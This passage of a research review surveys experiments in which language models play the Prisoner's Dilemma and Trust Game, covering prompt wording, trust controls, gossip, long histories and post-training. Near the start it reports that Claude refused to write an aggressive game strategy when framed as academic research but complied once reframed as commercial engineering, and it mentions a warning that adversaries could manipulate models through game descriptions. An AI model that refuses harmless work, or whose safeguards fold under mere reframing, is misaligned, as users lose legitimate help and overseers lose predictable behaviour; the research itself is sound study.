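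The prompt also affected which attitude scored higher. Against the aggressive strategies GPT-4o produced from the basic prompt, other aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round and cooperative ones 1.55. In another version, GPT-4o first planned for a situation such as a trade negotiation, described without any game theory, and then adapted its plan to the game. Against the aggressive strategies from this version, cooperative strategies earned 2.08 points a round and aggressive ones 1.65.

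The story could also determine whether a model would comply. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy in a story about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. It stopped refusing when the story was about commercial engineering instead.

Willis and colleagues then simulated competition in populations of twelve players. In each step, everyone played everyone else, and a copy of one player replaced another player picked at random. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until all players had the same attitude. Aggression took over in 4 to 19 per cent of the populations that started with four players of each attitude, compared with the third expected if the attitudes had been equally successful. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by accident, the figure rose to between 15 and 37 per cent, perhaps because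 accidents make deliberate aggression harder to recognise.

### Checking that the model understands the game

Some odd choices are mistakes. GPT-3.5 often defected in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating always earns more, and Lorè and Heydari considered spite as an explanation. But when they asked for its reasons, GPT-3.5 wrote that 2 points were more than 3. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose, but defection by a player that gets this comparison wrong is little evidence of spite.

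Researchers use a comprehension check to look for such errors before they interpret the choices. They ask the model questions with known answers, such as what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, or how often the opponent has defected so far. In *Nicer than Humans*, first released in 2024, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) developed a systematic check of whether a model understands the rules and can read the record of earlier rounds.

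In one study, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played games of 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and others often. All three models tended not to defect first, and overall they cooperated at least as much as people typically do. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

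Defecting always earns more against a random opponent, so a model that passes the comprehension check and still cooperates has probably not misread the payoffs. It may give weight to the opponent's payoff as well as its own, or it may have failed to detect that the opponent never reacts to its moves.

A model that understands the rules may still use them badly. The DeepSeek model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* often recognised tit-for-tat but then kept reasoning and abandoned the right answer. A model may also pass a check on the rules with one wording and fail it with another, so researchers who compare wordings need to repeat the check for each.

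### What the goal sentence tests

An instruction to maximise total points makes the experiment a test of how well the model pursues a goal set by someone else. Without a stated goal, the model has to decide how much the points matter, so its choices can reveal a preference or a habit, and none of them is wrong. Under the instruction, defecting is right in a single game but can be a poor strategy in a long one, as it was for the three models that opened with defection when Pal and colleagues told them to maximise their own points.

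Few experiments isolate the effect of the goal, but one by Fulin Guo, which Phelps and Russell describe, comes close. Guo told GPT-3.5 to pretend to be human and to prioritize profit and strategic thinking. In a second version, Guo added social preferences to these priorities, and the model cooperated more, especially after a first round in which it had exploited a cooperative partner.

If one study's prompt states a goal and another's doesn't, the two can report different cooperation rates for the same model and payoffs without contradicting each other. Leaving the goal out does not make a prompt neutral, because the model then has to supply one.

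### Noise or part of the game?

Researchers who regard wording as noise can cite bullet points and capital letters, which give no information about the situation. Their remedy is to write many versions of a prompt, choose among them at random and report both the average and the spread, as Phelps and Russell did. Repeating one prompt does not help, because thirty runs with the persona written as prose and thirty with it written as a list lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-5.2.

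Others can reply that the model has only the text. It receives no money, so the words around the matrix determine what a point is worth and who the other player is. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people also played differently depending on whether the game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community project. An average of results from games between friends and games between rival executives would not describe behaviour in either situation. Lorè and Heydari also warn that an adversary could manipulate a model through the choice of description.

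The view that wording effects are noise is convincing for formatting but not for goals, roles and relationships. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* makes a similar distinction, based on whether a change corresponds to anything meaningful in the situation researchers want to study. It treats the description of the game as meaningful and the format of the persona or the history as irrelevant. By this standard, a claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates steadily with a copy of itself fails, because its cooperation depends on how the persona is formatted.

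Averaging over formats gives a better estimate of a model's general tendency, but it does not protect anyone who uses the model with a single prompt. If a company gives all its agents the same persona written in bullet points, an odd reaction to the bullets will affect every agent instead of cancelling out.

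## What do language models do as investors and as trustees?

People who play the Trust Game send about half of their money on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin that Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) cite in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*. Yan and colleagues take their mean human return ratio of 0.372 (standard deviation 0.114) from the same meta-analysis. With the usual multiplier of 3, that ratio gives the investor $1.12 for each dollar sent, a small profit. A ratio one standard deviation lower would give the investor 77 cents.

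### GPT-4 and the controls for trust

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several older or smaller models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and every model played the investor as each persona. The models also wrote out their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing how much to send.

Most of the GPT-4 personas sent more than $5.97, the average in Cox's experiment. Vicuna-7b, a small open model, sent the most, and a version of GPT-3.5 sent the least. Xie and colleagues count a transfer as trust if it is positive, within the investor's budget and consistent with the written reasoning. A transfer meant as a gift can also meet these conditions. One GPT-4 persona that sent the full $10 wrote about trusting the other player, but also about wanting to add something to another person's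 life.

The control games help separate the two motives. The table compares GPT-4 with the people in the original experiments. The last two rows come from a choice between a fixed sum and a gamble with a 46 per cent chance of paying off.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of the average transfer that disappears when no return is possible** | 39% | 9% |
| **Take the risk when another player decides the outcome** | 54% | 72% |
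| **Take the risk when chance decides the outcome** | 29% | 21% |

The 60-cent drop that the first row is based on is the strongest evidence that GPT-4's transfers should not be called trust, but it was barely significant (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test). The partner's gender had a slightly larger effect. GPT-4 sent 55 cents more than usual to a woman and 21 cents less to a man, a difference of 76 cents.

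In the other two rows, GPT-4's choices strongly favored relying on a player over relying on chance. The prompt stated the same odds in both cases, so higher expectations cannot explain the difference. The choices may reflect a preference for trusting someone or for outcomes in which the other player gains. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people preferred relying on chance, so the human benchmark is uncertain.

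GPT-4 also took the risk more often as the stated chance of a good outcome rose, while Vicuna-13b did not. GPT-4 can therefore take odds into account when the prompt includes them. In the ordinary Trust Game it has to estimate the odds, and the dictator control suggests that this estimate had little influence on how much it sent, so most of its average transfer looks like generosity.

Xie and colleagues also ran sixteen repeated games each with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in which two personas of the same model played each other. They looked for three patterns that are common among people: trustees usually return more than the investor sent, the share they return stays stable until the last round, and the amounts do not change sharply between rounds. These patterns appeared in 88, 88 and 100 per cent of GPT-4's games, respectively, and in 63, 56 and 44 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Steady amounts are weak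 evidence of trust, however, because an investor who ignored the trustee and sent 5 dollars every round would also be steady.

### When "profit-maximizing" stops investment

Li and colleagues tested whether models adjust to the trustee. The models invested for ten rounds with a program that returned the same share of the tripled sum every round, either nothing, half or all. Before each round, the prompt gave the number of rounds left and the average amounts sent and returned so far. It also described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant.

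The researchers report each model's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. These figures determine the average transfer, because an investor who sends x dollars a round to a program that returns a share q of the tripled transfer earns 10 + (3q − 1)x dollars a round. The table gives the approximate results in dollars.

| Model | Instruction | Program returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
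|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Profit-maximizing | 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| | Helpful | 0.8 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | Profit-maximizing | 0.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| | Helpful | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| **o1-mini** | Profit-maximizing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Helpful | 0.4 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| **o3-mini** | Profit-maximizing | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| | Helpful | 0.8 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

Li and colleagues describe a collapse of trust in o1-mini and o3-mini, then-recent OpenAI reasoning models, but it happened under only one of the three instructions. As a "helpful" assistant, o3-mini sent almost everything to the programs that paid it back and very little to the one that didn't. As a "risk-seeking" assistant, it sent all 10 dollars every round, even to the program that never returned anything.

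The researchers argue that o1-mini and o3-mini confuse maximising profit with short-sighted self-interest. The written reasoning supports this. In one excerpt, the model calls the exchange a one-shot game, notes that a selfish receiver would keep everything, and sends nothing. In a later round, o3-mini cites the record of zero transfers and zero returns as a reason to keep sending nothing. It never sent anything, so it could not learn that the program was trustworthy. Three of the models that Pal and colleagues told to maximise their points made a similar mistake by defecting in the first round of a long Prisoner's Dilemma.

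The model could have tested the program by risking $1. Suppose it sends $1 in the first round and, if the program returns half of the tripled amount, sends all $10 in each of the remaining nine rounds. It gains $45.50 in total if the program keeps returning half and loses $1 if the program returns nothing, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that the program keeps returning half is above about 2 per cent. Sending nothing is the backward-induction answer against a selfish trustee, but an investor should choose it only if nearly certain of facing one.

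Li and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's better results to forward planning and early signs of an ability to reason about other minds. Its transcripts suggest that knowledge of published experiments is another explanation. In one, the model wrongly concluded that it would meet a new receiver each round, because the instructions mention a random match. It then worked out that sending pays if receivers return more than a third, recalled that people in trust experiments often do, and decided to send all 10 dollars each round. That would have been a poor decision against a program that returned nothing, but the model usually did adjust, as its low average transfer to that program shows.

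### Games that a model plays against itself

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play both investor and trustee. The researchers used the chatbots through the companies' public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe early versions. Each player started with 12 points, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. They compared three versions of the game, one with a single round, one with six rounds, and one in which a die could end the game after any of the first five rounds. The human comparison data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

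In the single game, people and all three models sent about half of their points. In the first round of the six-round game, played with the same partner throughout, people and Claude sent over 60 per cent, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard stayed near 50.

The models' repayments differed more from people's. The next table shows the share of all their points, including their own 12, that trustees returned. These shares are lower than return ratios, which count only the points a trustee received.

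| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single game** | 17% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| **First of six rounds** | 34% | 51% | 21% | 17% |

An investor who sends 8 points gives the trustee 24, which brings the trustee's total to 36, so the investor breaks even if the trustee returns 22 per cent of that total. At the average rates in the table, an investor who sent 8 points to a person would lose about 2 in the single game and gain about 4 in the first round of the longer one. People apparently returned more in the longer game because they had a relationship to protect. With Claude and Bard as trustees, the same investment would make a small profit in the single game and a loss in the longer one. ChatGPT-4 returned a generous share in both games.

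People also responded to each other from round to round. When a trustee's returned share rose by 10 percentage points, the investor's next transfer rose by about 14. ChatGPT-4's and Bard's transfers barely changed, and Claude's fell by about 2 points. Claude's higher opening transfers also disappeared when a die roll could end the game, so Ou and colleagues call such adjustments random rather than stable.

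The design could account for part of this. The researchers asked each model to play thirty single games or five longer ones against itself in one request, so the investor never faced an independent partner that might act unexpectedly. Li and colleagues gave their models a partner that followed a fixed rule, and most of those models adjusted to it. Later models may also be better at this.

Ou and colleagues then told the models to play as selfish or unselfish people. This changed the amounts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching models. As a selfish trustee, Claude returned nothing in either the single or the six-round game. As a selfish investor, however, it sent 20 per cent in the single game, 66 per cent at the start of the six-round game and 18 per cent when a die roll could end play. The instruction to be selfish evidently gave Claude a clear rule as trustee but not as investor.

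### What models expect a trustee to return

Asking a model once what a trustee will return gives a single number, which may depend heavily on the examples in the prompt. Yan and colleagues wanted the whole range of return ratios that a model considers plausible before it sees any evidence, which statisticians call a prior. They recovered it by feeding the model's answers back to it:

1. Choose a starting return ratio, such as 0.9.
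2. Simulate five trustees who received 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 dollars. Each returns every dollar with probability 0.9.
3. Show the model the five results and ask what fraction of 100 tokens a trustee would return in a new interaction.
4. Replace 0.9 with the model's answer and go back to step 2.

This produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Five results are limited evidence, so the model's answer reflects both those results and its prior expectations. Each new set of results carries both influences forward, and the effect of the starting ratio fades.

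Suppose a model's prior has the human mean of 0.372 and the human standard deviation. In the statistical model that Yan and colleagues use, this prior carries about as much weight as observing 17 dollars, while the five simulated trustees handled 75 dollars. If the starting ratio is 0.9, the expected first answer is (17 × 0.372 + 75 × 0.9)/92, or 0.80, and the next two are about 0.72 and 0.66. After thirty steps, the starting ratio has almost no effect. Because the simulated returns are random, the answers keep varying around the prior's mean, and their spread indicates how certain the model is. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of thirty steps for each of 20 models, with nine different starting ratios.

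The chain reproduces a prior exactly only if each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model gives its average estimate instead, the chain has the right centre but too little spread. In the example above, its standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.11.

The models' predictions of how much trustees would return varied widely. GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns than people give, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B produced distributions with two peaks, as if for two kinds of trustee. Models that scored as riskier on a safety benchmark tended to have more human-like distributions, but this was the only significant result among three benchmarks (p = 0.039) and could be due to chance.

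The close match between GPT-4.1 and people may partly reflect memory. The prompt has the model imagine that it is a behavioural economist and describes the original experiment, whose results are widely published. A model that had learned the usual averages would give human-like answers even if it played differently itself. When GPT-4.1 played the trustee, the prior from the chains predicted its choices with a typical error of 0.119, against 0.127 for the human distribution and 0.161 for a prior that treats all ratios as equally likely. GPT-4.1's expectations are therefore related to its own play, although the human distribution predicts that play almost as well.

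The expected return also depended on who the investor was. When Yan and colleagues replaced the neutral investor with public figures and professions, the average share GPT-4.1 predicted would be returned ranged from 0.298 to 0.447. With a multiplier of 3, the investor would lose 11 cents per dollar at the lowest prediction and gain 34 cents at the highest. Describing the investor as kind but not competent raised the prediction from 0.184 to 0.345, above the break-even point of one third, while describing the investor as competent but not kind raised it only to 0.201.

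### Gossip and the length of the game

A trustee who will never meet the investor again may still have a reason to return money if others hear about it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) never paired the same two models twice, but let models post public messages about their partners' behaviour. They prompted each model to be rational and far-sighted, and to give other players' welfare no intrinsic weight.

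Most of the evidence on game length comes from a simpler donation game, in which one player can give up 1 unit so that another receives 5. With a known last round, backward induction rules out donations among selfish players, even with gossip. In an endless game, gossip can sustain donations if players care enough about the future. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models followed these predictions closely. With gossip and a known last round, o4-mini donated 2 per cent of the time and the other three never did. When the prompt described an endless game, the four donated between 69 and 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini donated at least 96 per cent of the time in both games.

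The researchers stopped both versions after 36 rounds, so the models were responding to the description of the game rather than its actual length. The prompts also advised backward induction for games with a last round, which may have contributed to the lack of donations in those games. Zhu and colleagues tested the models without strategic advice only in endless games, where the two strongest reasoning models still donated almost all the time.

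Zhu and colleagues report Trust Game results only for endless games. The table shows what share, on average, investors sent of their money and trustees returned of the tripled sum.

| Model | Sent, no gossip | Sent, gossip | Returned, no gossip | Returned, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 70% | 0% | 47% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 1% | 15% | 0% | 6% |
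| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 20% | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 39% | 47% | 67% | 77% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 19% | 24% | 27% | 30% |

Two other models, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sent almost nothing with or without gossip. The averages come from only five runs, and some are very uncertain. DeepSeek's 70 per cent, for example, has a standard error of 19 percentage points.

Without gossip, a trustee gains nothing by returning money, so the reasoning models' refusal to invest was correct under their instructions. With gossip, DeepSeek's reasoning mode returned 47 per cent of what it received, or $1.41 for each dollar invested, which made investment profitable. GPT-4o mini returned two thirds even when nobody else would find out, which benefited investors but went against its instruction to look after only itself.

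These results don't show whether investment would collapse in a Trust Game with a known last round. In earlier tests with GPT models, Li and colleagues replaced the known number of rounds with a 10 per cent chance of ending and saw no significant change in what investors sent. Their trustees were fixed programs, so none of these studies tested whether a known last round changes what language models return as trustees.

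### The missing test of the multiplier

All five of these studies fix the multiplier at 3, and two related studies don't vary it either. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) gives investors personas and pairs them with scripted trustees, but it also triples the transfer. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) compares games with different budgets, which changes how much an investor can send but not the profit on each dollar. Tewolde and colleagues use a multiplier of 4, but their game differs in other ways that would obscure the effect of the larger multiplier. Other researchers may have varied the multiplier.

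Li and colleagues varied the returned share, which is the closest substitute for varying the multiplier. For a selfish investor, only the product of the two matters. A program that returns everything at a multiplier of 3 is worth as much as one that returns half at a multiplier of 6. Moving from half to everything quadruples the profit on each dollar, from 50 cents to 2 dollars, yet profit-maximizing GPT-4o mini raised its average transfer only from about $4.90 to $5.50, and DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered its own. A selfish investor who knew the program's rule would send all 10 dollars in both cases, so sending less than that is a bigger mistake than responding little to the higher profit. The models also had to learn the share from experience, whereas a prompt would state the multiplier.

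Changing the multiplier from 3 to 2 would be a much sharper test. An investor who expects the human return ratio of 0.372 expects to get back $1.12 per dollar sent at a multiplier of 3, but only 74 cents at 2. If that investor is selfish and indifferent to risk, it should send everything at 3 and nothing at 2. A model that sends half because people usually do would send half at both multipliers. A generous model might also send less at 2, because each dollar sent then gives the trustee less, so the dictator game would need the same change in multiplier.

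Trustees with different motives would return different shares of the money they receive. In the original game, where both players start with the same amount, a trustee who wants both to finish equal must return 75 per cent at a multiplier of 2 and 62.5 per cent at 4. A trustee who wants only to protect the investor from a loss can return 50 per cent at 2 and 25 per cent at 4. One who habitually splits the money would return half at either multiplier.

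## What happens when the same models play both games?

Most experiments use only one of the two games, so a difference between their results could come from the models or the prompts as easily as from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play both games with almost identical prompts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers immediately. Each model played all six, including a copy of itself, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The prompt told each model to maximise its own total points.

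### A single round

In a single round, the recent models almost always defected. The average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 1.10. Mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2, so about 10 per cent of moves were cooperative. In the Trust Game the average payoff was 4.56, equivalent to 10 investments in 108 games. Most of this cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models. It cooperated about half the time in both games, while the other five defected in all or nearly all of their trials.

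The recent models defected even as investors, who have no dominant action and must first predict the trustee's choice. They don't need to write out this reasoning to defect, since the version of Gemini that answers immediately also defected. Earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperate less than others. Tewolde and colleagues found hardly any difference, because the models without such training defected too.

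The recent models were following their instruction to maximise points, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner if they didn't have that goal. GPT-4o's cooperation is not clear evidence of generosity either. In some answers, it recognised that one action was dominant but still submitted a mixture of both to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a pattern, but in a single Prisoner's Dilemma it only lowers the player's score. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points in the single game, while the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

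### Repetition with the same partner

In the repeated games, the prompt stated that there was an 80 per cent chance of another round and that the partner would see the model's action and might react to it. It also showed the last three rounds.

The table compares the average payoffs of all six models. In the rescaled columns, mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. The last two rows, included for comparison, involve no repetition. A mediator is a third party that can choose on the players' behalf, and a contract sets payments between the players that depend on their actions.

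| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Rescaled | Trust Game | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 1.10 | 0.10 | 4.56 | 0.09 |
| **Repeated, same partner** | 1.77 | 0.77 | 9.31 | 0.89 |
| **Repeated, new partners, simple record** | 1.41 | 0.41 | 8.00 | 0.67 |
| **Repeated, new partners, wider record** | 1.36 | 0.36 | 6.55 | 0.43 |
| **Mediator** | 1.83 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 0.81 |
| **Contract** | 1.84 | 0.84 | 8.67 | 0.78 |

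The models cooperated a great deal in both games when they played the same partner repeatedly. Across all four games in the study, contracts scored highest (0.80) and repetition scored lower (0.59), but that gap comes from the other two games. In the Trust Game, plain repetition scored higher than either a mediator or a contract.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rescaled 0.77 means that 77 per cent of moves were cooperative, with early rounds counting more than late ones. In the Trust Game, only the investor's choice changes the joint payoff, so 0.89 means that investors invested in 89 per cent of rounds. This score does not measure how often trustees shared.

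Some indirect evidence suggests that trustees shared the money. An investor earns nothing if the trustee keeps the money but at least 4 points for holding back, and investors could see the last three rounds. Models trying to maximise their own points would probably not have continued investing in 89 per cent of rounds if trustees had usually kept everything. It is also unlikely that one model exploited all the others. A model that always kept the money as trustee, met investors that never stopped investing, and received a fair share as investor would have averaged 15 points, but the highest average was 9.57.

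The Trust Game's lead over the Prisoner's Dilemma in cooperation is less solid than the table suggests. Theory gives a reason to expect a lead, since a player needs less confidence in the partner to start cooperating in this Trust Game (a one in eight chance of a cooperative partner, compared with one in four in the Prisoner's Dilemma). But Tewolde and colleagues also ran the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four other combinations of continuation probability and visible history. Cooperation in all four was between 0.84 and 0.86, which is higher than with the main combination and only slightly below the Trust Game's 0.89.

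In the same runs, neither δ nor the length of the record made much difference to cooperation with a fixed partner. Average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 at a δ of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 1.85, 1.77 and 1.85 with two, three and four visible rounds. This was a mild test of δ, because all three values are above both the critical value of 0.5 and the two thirds at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, so a selfish player could have good reason to cooperate at any of them. The confidence a player needs in the partner falls from 43 per cent at a δ of 0.7 to 11 per cent at 0.9, but the models did not respond to that change. δ varied only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, 0.7 would have been much closer to the trustee's critical value of 0.625.

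These results differ sharply from those of Pal and colleagues, who found that the instruction "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o open a repeated game with defection. GPT-4o was in both studies, and with a similar goal it averaged 1.75 points in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an average that requires a lot of cooperation. The newer prompt gives the chance of another round, includes a reminder that an action now may influence the partner later, and lets most of the models reason first. Any of these could have kept GPT-4o from treating a long game as a single round. The reminder seems the most likely cause, since the version of Gemini that answers without reasoning cooperated as much as the one that reasons.

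### A new partner every round

A player exploited by a fixed partner can retaliate in the next round, but when partners change, another player has to do so. In this version, Tewolde and colleagues drew a new partner for each round and showed the model that partner's recent games. A wider record also included the games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.

Cooperation fell in both games, from 0.77 to 0.41 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 0.89 to 0.67 in the Trust Game. The fall may be smaller in the Trust Game because of how cooperation is measured, since a trustee who starts keeping the money lowers the score only after investors react.

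The models did worse with the wider record than with the simple one. The drop was clear in the Trust Game (from 0.67 to 0.43), but the difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be chance. In theory, players can sustain cooperation with strangers if they can see when a defection was a punishment. The wider record shows this, while in the simple record someone who defects against a known defector looks like any other defector. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the additional history, or the way the prompt presents it, does more harm than good.

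Across the games with changing partners, models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had just defected. Because the models punish defection without rewarding cooperation, a few defections can spread through a population of them.

With the simple record, changing partners also reversed the expected effect of δ. A longer future makes a good reputation more valuable, so payoffs would be expected to rise with δ. Instead, the rescaled payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. With the wider record there was no steady trend.

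### Which models would spread, and the reasons they give

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that score best. The calculation starts with equal shares of all six models and runs for 1,000 steps. In each step, models with higher payoffs gain share from those with lower ones. The payoffs come from matches already played, so the models don't learn and only their shares change.

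In the single Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o would earn only 0.47 points against the final population, which averages 1.00. With repetition, the average rises from 1.77 to 1.98 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 9.31 to 9.99 in the Trust Game, almost the full payoff of mutual cooperation. Models that cooperate well with one another earn more than those that end up defecting, so they come to dominate the population. The result depends on which models are in the pool. None of the six was built to exploit the others, and Tewolde and colleagues leave testing agents built for that purpose to later work.

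The models' written reasoning contained almost no moral arguments, which suggests that they treated cooperation as a way to earn points. GPT-5.2 sorted this reasoning into 15 possible kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, even where the models cooperated. In repeated games, models also often considered how their move would influence the partner and whether they could trust them. They hardly ever wrote about beating the other player or making the payoffs equal. In single rounds, only the reasoning version of Gemini mentioned trust or the common good, and it did so only a few times. However, a written reason does not prove what caused a choice, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the players whose reasoning it classified.

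### Longer records

Language models can read far more than three rounds of history at once. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models between 0 and 80 past rounds. Seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds in the same four kinds of game. The researchers told the models that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and asked them to aim for the highest long-run total and to reason before each choice.

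With no visible history, the models tended to defect, and in the Trust Game they almost never cooperated. Showing them two past rounds raised cooperation sharply. As the visible history grew longer, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a decline the researchers call the memory curse. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

Some of the declines were severe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time with two visible rounds and 21 per cent with 80. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51 per cent to just under 10, and its average payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

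A rational player could ignore the older rounds, so a longer record should do no harm. Liu and colleagues propose that it reduces cooperation between models because one stray defection provokes retaliation, and both remain in the prompt for dozens of rounds. The model then keeps responding to a history full of defections. To test this, they replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, and much of the lost cooperation returned. This is good evidence that the record's content matters, not just its length.

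Reasoning seems to worsen the decline in cooperation, which was often smaller when the models had to choose without writing out their reasoning. When they did reason, the models that went on cooperating used more forward-looking language. The researchers counted forward-looking words and words focused on history and risk. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking words made up 50 per cent of the combined count for models that went on cooperating and 34 per cent for those whose cooperation declined.

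This is consistent with the small effect of record length that Tewolde and colleagues found in repeated games. They compared two, three and four visible rounds in matches of only fifteen rounds, which left little time for old defections to accumulate.

### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In post-training, they fine-tune it on example answers and usually optimise it further for human preferences or other rewards. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, tested whether the memory curse becomes stronger across these stages. They compared three released versions of each of seven small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), from before post-training, after fine-tuning and after further optimisation. Three copies of a version usually played together for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

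Averaged over six games with two options, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point before post-training, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after further optimisation. Most of the change therefore came with fine-tuning on example answers, and the 3-point difference after further optimisation is small enough to be chance. Six of the seven models followed this pattern. The exception was InternLM2, where the longer record lowered cooperation by 8 points before post-training and only 2 to 3 points afterwards.

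The one detail that differs between the two games' results is that the further optimised versions lost more cooperation on average than the fine-tuned ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma but less in the Trust Game.

*COOPSHIFT* also varied the payoffs. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each of three players starts a round with 2 points and can give up c points to give each of the others b points. If all three cooperate, each gives up c and receives 2b. A player who defects once saves c but no longer receives 2b in later rounds if the others never cooperate again, so the critical δ is c/(2b). The table shows the seven models' average cooperation rate with 40 visible rounds.

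| Benefit received per point of cost (2b/c) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical δ** | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| **Before post-training** | 54% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| **After fine-tuning** | 16% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| **After further optimisation** | 12% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The stated continuation probability was 0.99, so patient players could have sustained cooperation in every column. The versions before post-training did not respond to the payoffs, while the post-trained versions lowered their cooperation by 2 or 3 points as the benefit shrank. In a public goods game from the same study, where players contribute to a shared pool, the post-trained versions cooperated about 10 points less when the return on a contribution was halved. They can therefore respond to payoffs, but they already cooperated so little in the Prisoner's Dilemma that their cooperation could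 not fall much further.

The 54 per cent in the first row averages models that nearly always cooperated with models that hardly ever did, so it does not show that models are generally cooperative until post-training. Before post-training, SmolLM2 cooperated in more than 99 per cent of moves at every payoff setting, and the model that Nemotron-Cascade was built from cooperated in about 1 per cent. Rates this extreme and constant look more like a habit of choosing one option than a decision about the game.

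Later training does not always reduce cooperation. The researchers tested seven successive versions of Nemotron-Cascade. After its developers trained it to follow instructions more closely, its average cooperation in five of the games rose from 39 to 53 per cent with the longer record.

### The multiplier in the three-player Trust Game

The Trust Game in *COOPSHIFT* has one investor and two trustees. The investor either keeps 10 points or invests 5 with each trustee. A multiplier of 2, 3 or 4 turns each investment into 10, 15 or 20 points, and each trustee then either keeps everything or returns a fixed amount between 6 and 9. With a return of 7, an investor who invests ends up with 14 points if both trustees return points, 7 if only one does and nothing if neither does. The investor therefore does better by investing than by keeping the 10 points only if both trustees return points.

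Each trustee returns the same 7 points whether they hold 10 or 20, so the multiplier does not affect the investor's possible payoffs, only what trustees stand to lose if the investor stops investing. A trustee's critical δ is the share they return, which ranges from 0.3 (6 points out of 20) to 0.9 (9 out of 10). A selfish investor should therefore react to a larger multiplier only by expecting trustees to be more reliable.

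It is still unknown whether the models followed either number. The study's tables of payoff responses cover its other six games but not the Trust Game. The study also lacks a test of whether investors send more when each dollar sent can earn them more, and a breakdown by multiplier would not replace that test.

The Trust Game's overall cooperation rate can also mislead. It gives the investor a weight of one third and the trustees two thirds, and trustees state what they would do even when the investor keeps the money, so a group in which nobody ever invested could score 67 per cent. The payoff average of Tewolde and colleagues counts only investment. The two studies' Trust Game figures are therefore not comparable, and neither measures trust and trustworthiness together.

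### What carries over from one game to the other

The results of Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games show little sign that models that do well in one game also do well in the other, as they should if cooperation were a stable trait of a model. The table shows each model's average payoff, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Repeated Trust Game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 1.82 (1) | 9.23 (4) |
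| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 1.81 (2) | 9.23 (5) |
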